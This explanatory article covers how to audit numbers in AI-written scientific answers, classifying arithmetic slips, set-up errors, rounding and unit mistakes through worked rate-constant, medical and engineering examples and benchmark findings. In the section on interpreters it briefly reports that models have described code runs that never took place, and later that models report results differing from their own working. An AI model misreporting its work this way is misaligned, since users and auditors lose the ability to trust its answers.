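# Auditing the numbers in AI-written scientific answers: arithmetic slips, rounding, units and constants

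## What is in a numerical derivation written by a model

A numerical audit of a scientific answer means recalculating its numbers and explaining any discrepancies. Teachers and engineers have long done this with worksheets written by people. They now also do it with solutions written by AI systems, which typically state a formula, substitute values, work through intermediate results and give an answer. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, note that researchers already use such systems for multi-step calculations as well as for looking things up and summarising. When the auditor's number differs from the printed one, the system may have made an arithmetic error, but there are several other possible causes, and they call for different repairs.

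The systems in question are language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. The model chooses each token from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

### Where the printed numbers come from

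When a model writes 8.314 × 298 = 2,477.6, it generates the digits after the equals sign the same way it generates the words around them. A line like this is a displayed calculation, which shows the inputs and the result, so anyone can redo it without knowing any chemistry. A bare statement such as "the exponent is 30.3" is harder to check because it gives no inputs to recompute the value from, though an auditor can compare it with a value worked out elsewhere.

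Most solutions contain both, in proportions that vary a good deal. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026), in *EngTrace*, gave eleven models a set of engineering problems generated from 150 templates and used a program to pick out every displayed calculation it could read. It found 2.8 per response for Kimi K3 and 10.2 for Qwen3-235B. An auditor has more chances to find errors when a model shows more of its arithmetic, so a raw count of faulty lines is a poor measure of which model calculates better.

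Many current models also work through the problem in a separate text before writing the solution. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes a response made of "thinking" blocks followed by text blocks that contain the final answer; OpenAI's *Reasoning models* uses the term "reasoning tokens". Users see little of this material. According to Anthropic, the text in a thinking block is a summary of the model's reasoning, never the raw version, and many of the company's models return the block empty by default. The visible solution is the text that the user receives as the answer. Gull and colleagues checked only this text, not any reasoning text that a provider returned separately.

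An auditor who sees only the printed solution can check whether its numbers are consistent, but not how the model got them. The model may have calculated a value to eight digits in its reasoning and printed three, or tried two methods and printed a number from one beside the formula from the other. The hidden reasoning clearly has some influence on the printed solution. When Gull and colleagues switched reasoning on for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that produced none at its default setting, most of the arithmetic lines their program had flagged disappeared.

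A printed number may also come from outside the model. A model can write a short program, have an interpreter (the software that executes programs) run it, and copy the output into the solution. Ran and colleagues compared the two routes on 436 problems in atmospheric science. In one mode the model had to write a Python function, and the interpreter's output counted as the answer. In the other the model reasoned in prose and wrote the answer itself. For models able to write working code, accuracy in the two modes differed by no more than about three percentage points.

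The working differed more than the scores did. In one kind of problem, the diameter of a particle depends on a correction factor that itself depends on the diameter, so the solver has to repeat the calculation until the value settles. Models answering in prose often stopped after one substitution or said that iteration was necessary without doing it, whereas a program could run the loop to the end. Using an interpreter removes the risk of arithmetic errors, but it will still execute a wrong formula.

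A reader also cannot assume that a model with access to an interpreter used it. Gull and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, an interpreter for a set of problems, and it used the interpreter on two thirds of them. Readers need a record of the execution to tell whether a number came from the interpreter or the model wrote it without running code, because models have occasionally described runs that never took place.

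### Terms of measurement and rounding

Judging whether a number is wrong requires a few terms from the science of measurement. *SP 330*, the account of the metric system by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a *unit*, which is a reference amount of that same quantity. A speed of 25 m/s is also 90 km/h. The *dimension* of a quantity stays the same when the unit changes, so every speed has the dimension of length divided by time. A temperature difference of one degree Celsius equals a difference of one kelvin, but the two scales have different zeros, so 25 °C is 25 + 273.15 = 298.15 K.

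A *physical constant* is a quantity whose value is fixed by nature or by international definition, such as the speed of light in vacuum, which is 299,792,458 m/s. Some constants are measured by experiment and carry an uncertainty. NIST's *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) gives the gravitational constant as 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with an uncertainty of 15 in the last two digits. (CODATA is an international committee on scientific data. According to NIST, its current set of values replaced the 2018 set in May 2024.) Other constants are exact. The molar gas constant R, which converts a temperature into an energy per mole of substance, is exact because it is the product of the Boltzmann constant and the Avogadro constant, both of which the metric system now fixes by definition. The table gives R as 8.314462618… J/(mol K), where the dots stand for further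 exact digits that the table omits.

The *significant figures* of a number are its meaningful digits, counted from the first nonzero digit, so 0.084 has two and 1.00 × 10¹³ has three. The *unit in the last digit* is the size of one step in the final digit shown, which is 0.1 for 30.3 and 0.001 for 0.693. A correctly rounded number is within half of that unit of the original number. For example, 36 may stand for anything between 35.5 and 36.5, for which NIST calculates a maximum rounding error of 1.4%.

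Rounding conventions differ. A spreadsheet rounds 3.450 to 3.5 at two significant figures. The older laboratory rule gives 3.4, because it rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit so that rounding up and rounding down balance over many numbers. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019) allows either method, so two careful people can report results that differ by one unit in the last digit.

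Missouri S&T's *Rules for Conversion and Rounding* gives the familiar classroom rule that a product or quotient should keep no more significant figures than the least precise number that went into it, so 113.2 × 1.43 = 161.876 becomes 162. The same NIST document tells laboratories not to round intermediate calculations. The two rules are compatible if a solver applies the classroom rule only to the final result, but applying it at every line breaks the NIST rule.

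*Error* here means a difference and implies no blame. The field's standard vocabulary, as reproduced by IMEKO, the international measurement confederation, defines it as "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value". For a calculation, the printed value replaces the measured one. The *absolute error* is that difference in the quantity's own unit. Writing 298 K for 298.15 K, for example, makes an absolute error of −0.15 K. The *relative error* is the difference divided by the reference value, here −0.05%. It has no unit, so it can be compared across different kinds of quantity, but it depends on where the scale's zero is. The same 0.15-degree difference is 0.6% of 25 °C, but that percentage has no physical meaning because the Celsius scale has its zero near the freezing point of water rather than at absolute zero.

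### The rate-constant problem

A small problem from chemistry brings all of these together. Some substances break down at a rate proportional to how much of them is left. The rate constant k gives the fraction that reacts per unit of time (strictly, over an interval short enough for the amount to have barely changed), and the half-life, the time in which half of the substance disappears, is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. The warmer the substance, the larger k becomes. The usual description of this dependence is the Arrhenius equation, which IUPAC, the international union of chemists, gives as

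k = A exp(−Ea/RT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and R is the gas constant. Ea, the activation energy, is roughly the energy barrier molecules must overcome to react. A, the pre-exponential factor, has the same unit as k and sets the rate the reaction would approach if the barrier did not matter. In the original form of the equation, A and Ea do not depend on temperature.

This example calculates the rate constant and half-life for A = 1.00 × 10¹³ per second, Ea = 75.0 kJ/mol and a temperature of 25 °C. The first step multiplies R by T to get an energy per mole. The second converts 75.0 kJ to 75,000 J and divides the activation energy by RT, so that the units cancel and leave a pure number. The third raises e to minus that number and multiplies by A to get the rate constant. The fourth divides ln 2 by the rate constant to get the half-life. The middle column below carries every digit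 through to the end and rounds only for printing. The right-hand column shows the kind of solution a language model writes.

| Step | Full precision | Model-style solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gas constant and temperature | R = 8.314462618… J/(mol K), T = 298.15 K | R = 8.314 J/(mol K), T = 298 K |
| RT | 2,478.96 J/mol | 8.314 × 298 = 2,477.6 J/mol |
| Ea/RT | 30.2547 | 75,000 / 2,477.6 = 30.3 |
| k | 0.7254 per second | 1.00 × 10¹³ × exp(−30.3) = 0.693 per second |
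| Half-life | 0.956 s | 0.693 / 0.693 = 1.00 s |

"Full precision" describes only the arithmetic. The calculation treats 75.0 kJ/mol as exactly 75, although the barrier may be known only to the nearest tenth. The middle column also can't be reproduced exactly from the values it prints. Dividing 75,000 by the printed 2,478.96 gives 30.2546, which is one unit lower in the last digit than the table's result, because the calculation used digits of RT that the table omits.

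The rate constant k in the model-style solution is 4.4% below the full-precision value (4.43% using the unrounded result of 10¹³ × exp(−30.3), 4.46% using the printed 0.693). The half-life is inversely proportional to k, so it is 4.7% too long. The solution still looks trustworthy, partly because its half-life is exactly one second, but it gives that round number only because k coincidentally matches ln 2 to three digits.

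So is the solution wrong, and in what sense? Published graders would disagree about it. Ran and colleagues accept any answer within 5% of the reference, and both k and the half-life would pass; the much narrower rule of Gull and colleagues would reject both. Neither verdict identifies what produced the gap, and a student or an engineer who wants to correct the solution needs to know that. Whether 4.4% matters is a separate question again, and the answer depends on what somebody means to do with the half-life. As for the cause, there are seven candidates:

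- An arithmetic slip: one of the printed results does not follow from the operation and the numbers in its own line.
- A set-up error: the formula, an input or an assumption is wrong for this problem, however well the model calculated afterwards.
- An inherited error: a late value, such as the half-life, follows correctly from an earlier value that was already wrong.
- A rounding artefact: the precision at which the model rounded its inputs or intermediate values accounts for the whole gap.
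- A unit or constant mistake: a kilojoule has passed for a joule somewhere, say, or R has a value that belongs to other units.
- A convention difference: the two columns rest on different but equally defensible definitions, constants or reference conditions.
- A value never computed as described: the printed number came from somewhere other than the steps printed above it.

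## Arithmetic slips, set-up errors and inherited errors

An arithmetic slip is the easiest of the seven causes to establish because all the evidence is on one line. Anyone with a calculator can see that 8.314 × 298 is not 2,577.6, even without knowing what the numbers stand for.

A set-up error is a wrong formula, assumption, input or method. The arithmetic that follows may be correct, so the auditor needs some knowledge of the subject, as well as a calculator, to find the error. An inherited error is a wrong value that follows correctly from an earlier wrong value, so correcting the earlier value and recalculating will fix it.

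### A test for each line

An auditor can separate the three by working through a suspect line in a fixed order:

1. Recompute the result from the inputs printed on the same line. If the two disagree by more than rounding can explain, the line contains a slip.
2. If they agree but the value is still wrong, trace each input back to the problem statement, a table of constants or an earlier line. An input that differs from its source, or that came from the wrong source, is a set-up error.
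3. If an input matches an earlier line and that earlier value is wrong, the error is inherited. Move to the earlier line and start again.
4. If every input is right, the formula or an assumption behind it must be wrong, which is again a set-up error.

Only step 1 works without outside knowledge. The other steps start from a reason to think the value is wrong, such as an answer key or a second calculation. A single line can also have two faults, since a model can use a wrong input and then multiply it incorrectly. So after fixing the earliest fault, the auditor has to recompute everything below it and check whether a discrepancy remains.

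In the rate-constant problem, for example, the model has swapped two digits in step 2 of the chain below, and everything else is sound.

| Step | Correct chain | Chain with one slip | Recomputed from its own inputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature | 298.15 K | 25 + 273.15 = 298.15 K | 298.15 | Correct |
| 2. RT | 2,478.8 J/mol | 8.314 × 298.15 = 2,487.8 J/mol | 2,478.8 | Slip |
| 3. Ea/RT | 30.257 | 75,000 / 2,487.8 = 30.147 | 30.147 | Inherited |
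| 4. k | 0.724 per second | 1.00 × 10¹³ × exp(−30.147) = 0.808 per second | 0.808 | Inherited |
| 5. Half-life | 0.957 s | 0.693 / 0.808 = 0.858 s | 0.858 | Inherited |

The swapped digits make RT only 0.36% too large, but the exponential magnifies this error, and k comes out about 12% too high. A grader who compares all five values with a key will mark four wrong, although correcting one mistake would fix them all. If the model had swapped two digits in the last line instead, the grader would have marked only one value wrong. A count of wrong values therefore depends heavily on how early the mistake came, and it overstates the number of mistakes whenever later values are calculated from a wrong one.

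Suppose instead that the model gets k right and then calculates the half-life as 1 / 0.724 = 1.38 s. The input and the division are correct, but 1/k is the average lifetime of a molecule, and the half-life is ln 2 / k. Checking the division would not reveal this set-up error.

### Running the written reasoning as code

Checking one line at a time is slow, and many solutions mix their arithmetic into sentences. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) correct all the arithmetic at once by translating the written reasoning into a short program and running it. Because the computer does the arithmetic correctly, the fault was not in the logic if the program's answer matches the true one. If the answer is still wrong, they classify the error as logical.

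One of their problems concerns a teacher who gives 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The weekly income is 33 × 15 × 15 = $7,425. If a solution correctly finds 495 student places but then prints 495 × 15 = 7,245, the program returns 7,425, which shows that the set-up was right and the multiplication was wrong. If another solution adds 5 and 8 to get 13 classes for the week, the program returns $2,925 because it contains the same mistake.

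The test is part of GSM-Ranges, a tool that replaces the numbers in school word problems with others at six scales, the largest running into the millions. The team built 5,000 problems at each scale from 100 original questions and gave them to nine models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translated only the responses whose final answer was wrong. The team checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

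Larger numbers don't change the reasoning a question requires, but most models made more logical errors as the numbers grew. In the worst case, Google's Gemma 2 2B, logical errors rose from 24.3% of responses at the smallest scale to 38.5% at the largest, while GPT-4o stayed near 5%. Non-logical errors rose from 1.9% to 68.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The models got many of the failed operations right when given them again without the surrounding story. Most of the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are more dated than the method. The one reasoning model in the study, o3-mini, made almost no arithmetic errors on a smaller sample.

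The method's main weakness is the translator. When GPT-4o could see the whole question, it tended to correct flawed logic while translating, which makes a set-up error look like an arithmetic one. Shrestha and colleagues therefore withheld the question and instructed the translator to reproduce every step, even if it made no sense.

A translator that has not seen the question cannot detect numbers that the response miscopied from it, such as 13,337,042 for 1,337,042. So the team gave GPT-4o a bare list of the question's numbers and told it to restore any that had been miscopied, which it did in all 50 cases they examined. They count these as non-logical errors. Under the definitions used here, they are set-up errors because the input is wrong, though the remedy is proofreading rather than a better method. An auditor who uses the test should log them separately. They were rare even at the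 largest scale, where Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B made 4 such errors in 100 responses and no other model made more than 1.

The test also understates how often models make arithmetic slips, because it counts a response with both a logical and an arithmetic error only as logical. A program also carries full precision from start to finish, so it removes rounding as well as slips. In the rate-constant problem, the auditor could not tell from a corrected answer whether a slip or rounding had caused the gap.

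The test is still useful without an answer key. If the executed answer differs from the printed one by more than rounding allows, something went wrong between the reasoning and the numbers. If they agree, the arithmetic is probably fine and any remaining doubt is about the method.

### Grading a calculation stage by stage

Medical calculations leave much more room for choosing the wrong formula than word problems do, because a clinician must pick the right equation and take the right values from a patient's notes before calculating. MedCalc-Bench, an existing set of such problems, accepted any final number within 5% of the reference. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) discarded 108 faulty cases and graded the formula, extracted values, arithmetic and final answer separately in the other 940. A case passed only if all four were correct.

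A language model graded the work. At the arithmetic stage it was given neither the reference answer nor the reference formula, so it could judge only whether each operation was done correctly. The researchers also recorded the first stage at which each failed case went wrong. This avoids the overcount in the half-life chain, because a wrong formula no longer adds a second and third failure later in the chain.

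Under this scheme, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Faulty steps behind acceptable answers explain some of the drop, but Wang and colleagues also replaced the 5% allowance with a far tighter one, so the 19-point difference does not measure hidden errors alone.

One of their cases shows what the old grading missed. High blood sugar dilutes the sodium in the blood, and doctors correct the measured sodium for this. The patient had a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, and the question specified the equation

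corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

which gives 137.248. The model wrote 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432. Its arithmetic is perfect. Its formula has the wrong coefficient and lacks the subtraction, but the answer is only 1.3% off because the measured sodium makes up most of the total. The correction itself, which is the only thing the model had to work out, is 18% too small.

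The researchers also sorted errors into eight categories and counted them under different conditions. The table gives the counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. "Code" means the model wrote a program and an interpreter ran it. "Formula lookup" means the system retrieved the relevant equation and gave it to the model.

| Type of error | Written reasoning | Code only | Formula lookup only | Both |
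|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Missing values | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, race or similar missing or misused | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |

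The table counts error labels, and one answer could receive several, so the first column adds up to 2,460 labels on 940 cases. Code removed almost four fifths of the arithmetic errors but did not reduce the formula errors. Formula lookup removed nearly three quarters of the formula errors and a much smaller share of the arithmetic ones. This is good evidence that slips and set-up errors have separate causes, because each responds to a different remedy.

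The absolute counts are less reliable. On a sample of 46 questions, the grading model agreed with medical experts about arithmetic errors 73.9% of the time, while non-experts agreed with them 95.7% of the time. The counts also varied widely with the choice of grader. For a version of the system without code, DeepSeek-R1 identified arithmetic as the first error in 31.9% of failures, compared with 7.0% for GPT-4.1.

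### What engineers found in 137 wrong answers

Gull and colleagues had people sort the errors. Each template in their benchmark, EngTrace, is a program that samples realistic values, generates an engineering question and computes every intermediate quantity needed for the answer. The benchmark has 2,250 problems across five branches of engineering, with fifteen from each template. The models had no tools in the main run.

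Because the intermediate values are known, a grader can see how much of a failed derivation was right. The wrong answers of the four lowest-scoring models contained 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate values. Some had every intermediate value right and only the final answer wrong. Across all models together, each additional intermediate value in a derivation raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth, but the trend was statistically significant for only three of the eleven models individually.

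The researchers drew 137 wrong answers from four models for the closer reading. Three engineers from the relevant branch read each answer without knowing which model had written it. They checked for six kinds of error in a fixed order and stopped at the first one they found: an invented value or equation, a wrong framing of the problem, a wrong formula, a unit error, a sign error, or an arithmetic or algebra error. The table shows the label that at least two of the three engineers chose.

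| Majority label | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 | 87 |
| Formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| Framing or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Invented value or equation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Answers read | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 | 137 |

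Calculation accounts for 87 of the 137, or 64%. The order of the questions lowers that count, because an answer with both a wrong formula and a slip is recorded as a formula error. But the category also includes faulty algebra. A model that rearranges an equation wrongly and then evaluates the result correctly has made a set-up error by the definitions used here, since every numerical line is correct when recomputed. The number of true slips among the 87 is therefore somewhat uncertain, but they clearly outnumber errors from any other single cause. The readers agreed closely with one another.

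### What remains when a computer does the arithmetic

Ran and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that frontier models are limited less by calculation than by judgement, by which they mean noticing when the usual method does not apply. They tested nine models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, on AtmosCoder-Bench, their atmospheric-science benchmark drawn from 13 textbooks. When the models answered through executed code, the best, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, got 97.6% right, and the weakest, Qwen-2.5-72B, got 41.1%.

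Their strongest evidence comes from what they call trap tasks. The team took a problem with a standard solution and changed one condition so that the solution no longer worked. They might push a quantity outside the range where an approximation holds, or reverse a direction so that a familiar sign convention fails. Other traps involved geometry, the choice of formula, two similar definitions, or averaging the wrong quantity. Before running any model, they calculated the number the old method would give.

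Models often returned exactly the predicted wrong answer. In the clearest case, seven of nine configurations (each a model with a given reasoning setting) did so. Arithmetic slips produce a spread of wrong values because there are many ways to get a multiplication wrong. When several models independently give the same wrong value, a shared wrong method is therefore by far the likelier explanation.

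Traps that took an approximation outside its valid range were the hardest, with 42% solved across all configurations. To separate judgement from general ability, a further analysis covered only traps whose original version the model had solved. On these, the failure rate ranged from 36% for the most vulnerable configuration to 3% for the least. Switching reasoning on helped every model but did not eliminate the problem.

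A textbook problem about factory smoke on a completely overcast night shows the same weakness. DeepSeek-V4-pro classified the air as stable on the grounds that nights are stable. But cloud cover keeps the ground from cooling, so the air is neutral and the smoke spreads differently. This error would make the answer wrong even if every later calculation were correct.

### Why the two findings differ

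Much of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks allow different kinds of error. AtmosCoder-Bench has an interpreter do the arithmetic, so models have little chance to make the slips that were most common in the engineers' reading. The medical counts show this effect for the same model and problems. Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors but not the formula errors, so formula errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

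But offering a model a tool is not enough. When Gull and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini access to an interpreter, its accuracy barely changed, from 86.2% to 85.9%, even though most of its wrong answers were calculation errors. The model used the interpreter on only 18% of the problems. Nobody has tested how models would score on EngTrace if they had to use an interpreter.

The engineers also gave conceptual labels (an invented value, a wrong framing or a wrong formula) more often on EngTrace's harder problems, in about a third of their readings of intermediate and advanced problems compared with 8% for easy ones. EngTrace's design keeps such errors down, because many questions state the equation to use and templates generally keep their values inside the range where the intended method holds. The trap tasks, by contrast, are designed to induce set-up errors. They show how easily a model can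 be led into one, but their failure rates don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary work.

The choice of models explains another part. Of the 137 wrong answers, 78 came from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B running without reasoning. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy over the full set of problems rose from 85.2% to 96.9%, and Gemma's from 87.2% to 94.2%, so many of the slips in the sample probably come from a setting that a careful user would avoid. For gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that reasons by default, conceptual errors were as common as calculation errors, at 18 each. It was also the only one of three models to gain clearly when the researchers supplied the governing equations. But model choice can't fully explain the pattern, because Claude Sonnet 5 also reasons by default and 12 of its 19 sampled errors were still calculation errors.

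*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a third comparison, from research-level physics. It turned 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters* into problems and gave them to six leading models of early 2026, with a code interpreter available. The best model scored 44.27 out of 100. For most of the models, wrong concepts or formulas accounted for roughly 45% to 55% of failures and calculation errors for 20% to 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, because most of its failures were incomplete answers. Hard problems and available tools therefore shift the balance towards set-up errors, but calculation errors remain a substantial minority. Zhang and colleagues, like the engineers, count bad algebra as a calculation error, and a model with an interpreter can still do its algebra in prose.

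No study has run the same models on both kinds of problem with and without compulsory code, so the exact contribution of each factor is unknown. For an auditor, a good place to look for arithmetic slips is a routine problem that a model without reasoning has worked out in prose. When the number came from executed code, or the problem contains an unusual condition, it is better to check the formula and assumptions before the digits.

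### Cases that strain the definitions

Sometimes a solution leaves out a factor and every line on the page is valid. The Cockcroft–Gault equation estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

For women the result must be multiplied by 0.85. For a 60-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, a solution that omits this factor prints 80 × 72 / 72 = 80 mL/min. The inputs and arithmetic are correct, but the right answer is 68, so the printed one is 18% too high. This is a set-up error, and rerunning the solution as code would return 80 again. An auditor who checks only what is printed will also miss it, because the 0.85 never appears. A light calculation that leaves out the inverse-square correction for distance has the same kind of error. An auditor can catch such omissions only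 by writing down the full formula from another source before reading the solution's version.

Errors can also partly cancel each other. The faulty sodium formula has a coefficient that is too small, which lowers the result, and omits a subtraction, which raises it. The model's original answer was 135.432, and the true value is 137.248. Correcting only the coefficient gives 139.648, and correcting only the subtraction gives 133.832, both further from the true value than the original answer. An auditor who fixes one error and sees the answer get worse may wrongly conclude that the fix was a mistake.

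For a patient with a glucose of exactly 300, the cancellation is complete because 0.016 × 300 and 0.024 × 200 are both 4.8. The faulty formula then gives the correct sodium, though it would give a wrong one at other glucose levels. Shrestha's test starts only from wrong answers, so it would never examine this solution. The definitions still cover it because they apply to the formula and to each line, whatever the final result.

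Wrong steps behind right answers are not unusual, but most are less dangerous than this. Gull and colleagues had engineers label 300 responses from five other models. The engineers found 178 incorrect steps in solutions with correct final answers, and 175 of those were slips. A slip can leave the final answer correct if it affects only a late digit or if the next line uses the correct value, but the line test catches it in both cases.

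The definitions are hardest to apply when a solution states a wrong rule but then gives the right number. The hydraulic radius of a water channel is its cross-sectional area A divided by its wetted perimeter P. One test solution gives R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The area is 6.48 and the perimeter is 7.5, so the division and the answer are correct, but the formula is inverted. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstatements of this general kind in otherwise clean solutions. Their numerical checks, including the one that recomputes displayed arithmetic, caught none. Four language models acting as judges did only somewhat better, each catching between 8 and 22 of the 60.

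Strictly speaking, such a line contains none of the three errors, because all three concern wrong values and this value is right. If the reasoning is run as code, the result depends on the translator. One that follows the symbols gets 7.5 / 6.48 = 1.157, while one that follows the numbers gets 0.864 and loses the mistake. It is best to record the line as a misstatement, separately from the numerical errors. The mistake doesn't affect this answer, but a reader who copies the formula for another channel will get a wrong one.

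## What arithmetic slips by language models look like

Recomputing a line shows whether it contains a slip, and the wrong digits often show what kind. A sum that is too low by exactly 100 is probably missing a carry. Two neighbouring digits in the wrong order suggest that the model had the right value and miswrote it. An auditor who knows these patterns can trace a slip faster and better judge which lines to check first.

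### How a model produces the digits

A language model writes the answer to a sum from left to right, whereas a person adding two long numbers on paper starts at the right, because each column may pass a carry to the next. Unless the model has already written out the working, it has to produce the leading digits before it reaches the columns whose carries may change them, so it must work out those carries internally.

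Researchers can test what a model has computed internally by training a small program, called a probe, to predict a quantity from the model's internal values. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used a probe on sums of three numbers to recover a column's total before any carry. That total can be anything from 0 to 27, so guessing would succeed less than 4% of the time. The probe succeeded 89% of the time on a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong. The model usually had the column total right even when it wrote the wrong digit, so the carry must be the main source of error.

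Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, handles carries in sums of up to six digits. Probes could read the carries from the model's internal values. But when Dalton altered those values to flip a carry, the answer changed as it should in at most 12.5% of 64 test cases. The experiment therefore could not show that the model uses the carry information the way a schoolchild does.

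### What went wrong in 10,000 additions

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, gives the most detailed account of the resulting errors. The team generated 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model for just the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without an interpreter. Without the interpreter, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

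Two kinds of error explained 92.4% of the failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5, and at least 55.6% for every model. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 427,365 + 352,442 is 779,807, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives 4,273,650 + 352,442 = 4,626,092. An answer counted as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 answers.

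The size of the shift depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to split numbers into groups of three digits, most often shifted by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models process one digit at a time and usually shifted by one place. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, and it was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group.

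The other common error is the *close carry*. It occurs at a column whose total, including any carry coming in, is 9 or 10. A total of 10 is only just enough to pass a one to the left, and a total of 9 falls just short. Converting 37 °C to kelvin involves such a column:

| Column | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Tenths | Hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of 273.15 + 37.00 | 2 | 7 + 3 | 3 + 7 | 1 + 0 | 5 + 0 |
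| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Correct digit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Digit without the carry from the units | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The correct conversion of 37 °C is 310.15 K, and losing the carry gives 300.15 K. The opposite error, adding a carry that should not be there, happens when the units digits add up to 9. For 16 °C, it gives 299.15 K instead of 289.15 K. Current models rarely fail on sums this short, but in the rate-constant problem at 37 °C, the lost carry would make k 62% too small.

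Bie and colleagues also propose a simple account of how often these errors occur. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If p is 1%, the chance of getting all 15 right is 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86, so about 14% of such sums go wrong.

To test this, the team took sums with exactly 15 close carries, set p to match each model's failure rate and compared the position of the first error with the formula's prediction. The match was close for Gemma 3 27B and looser for some other models, several of which were less likely to fail at the last close carry. The formula is therefore a fair approximation for long sums. Applying it to whole solutions is an extrapolation, but it gives a sense of scale. If each of ten displayed calculations has a 1% chance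 of a slip, about one solution in ten contains at least one.

### Numbers that change in copying

A wrong number can also come from copying. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on writing programs that contain a list of decimals with about 28 digits each. With 100 numbers in the list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied all of them correctly in every run, while six of the models never produced a perfect copy. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs produced one. Often the output stopped early or contained none of the numbers. Most scientific answers need only a handful of inputs, so these failure rates don't apply to them. But the experiment does show that running code doesn't protect against copying errors, because an interpreter will add up an incomplete list without raising an error.

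Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, had four reasoning models predict the output of short programs and then read the reasoning behind each failure. Across about 17,000 runs on valid inputs, they attributed about 670 failures to computation errors. In another 97, the model misread the input, and in 116 it worked out the right result but reported a different one. In one of those 116, Gemini 2.5 Flash arrived at the string "aaayyyaba" but reported "aaayyyaab", with the last two letters swapped. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call this an unfaithful conclusion. In their simplest example, the reasoning derives x = 5 but concludes that x = 7.

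Small models seem to choose their final answer largely by where a number appears in the working. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with one to three billion parameters on school word problems. Their final answers matched the last number in the working 96% to 97% of the time. When Liu replaced that number with a wrong one and left the earlier steps intact, two of the three models repeated the wrong number in more than 90% of cases. Models with seven or eight billion parameters were more selective. An auditor who sees a final answer that looks wrong can therefore check whether it is simply the last number the model wrote, such as a subtotal.

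### Reading the wrong digits

The table turns these findings into a guide for an auditor.

| What the solution shows | Example | Likely cause | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit off by one | 273.15 + 37 = 300.15 | A lost or extra carry | The column to the right of the wrong digit; a total of 9 or 10 points to a close carry |
| Wrong from the first digit onwards | 427,365 + 352,442 = 4,626,092 | Misaligned numbers | The sum with one number shifted by one place, then by three |
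| Two neighbouring digits swapped | 8.314 × 298.15 = 2,487.8 | A correct value, miswritten | The line itself, then the difference between the two results |
| A digit missing | k = 0.754 where the calculation gives 0.7254 | A correct value, miswritten | The line itself, then a digit-by-digit comparison |
| An input that differs from its source | 8.314 × 289.15 = 2,404.0 at 25 °C | A miscopied input | The line with the source's value, and every line below it |
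| A final answer that differs from the working | 0.956 s in the last step, 0.965 s in the closing sentence | A misreported result | The last step, then a comparison with the closing sentence |

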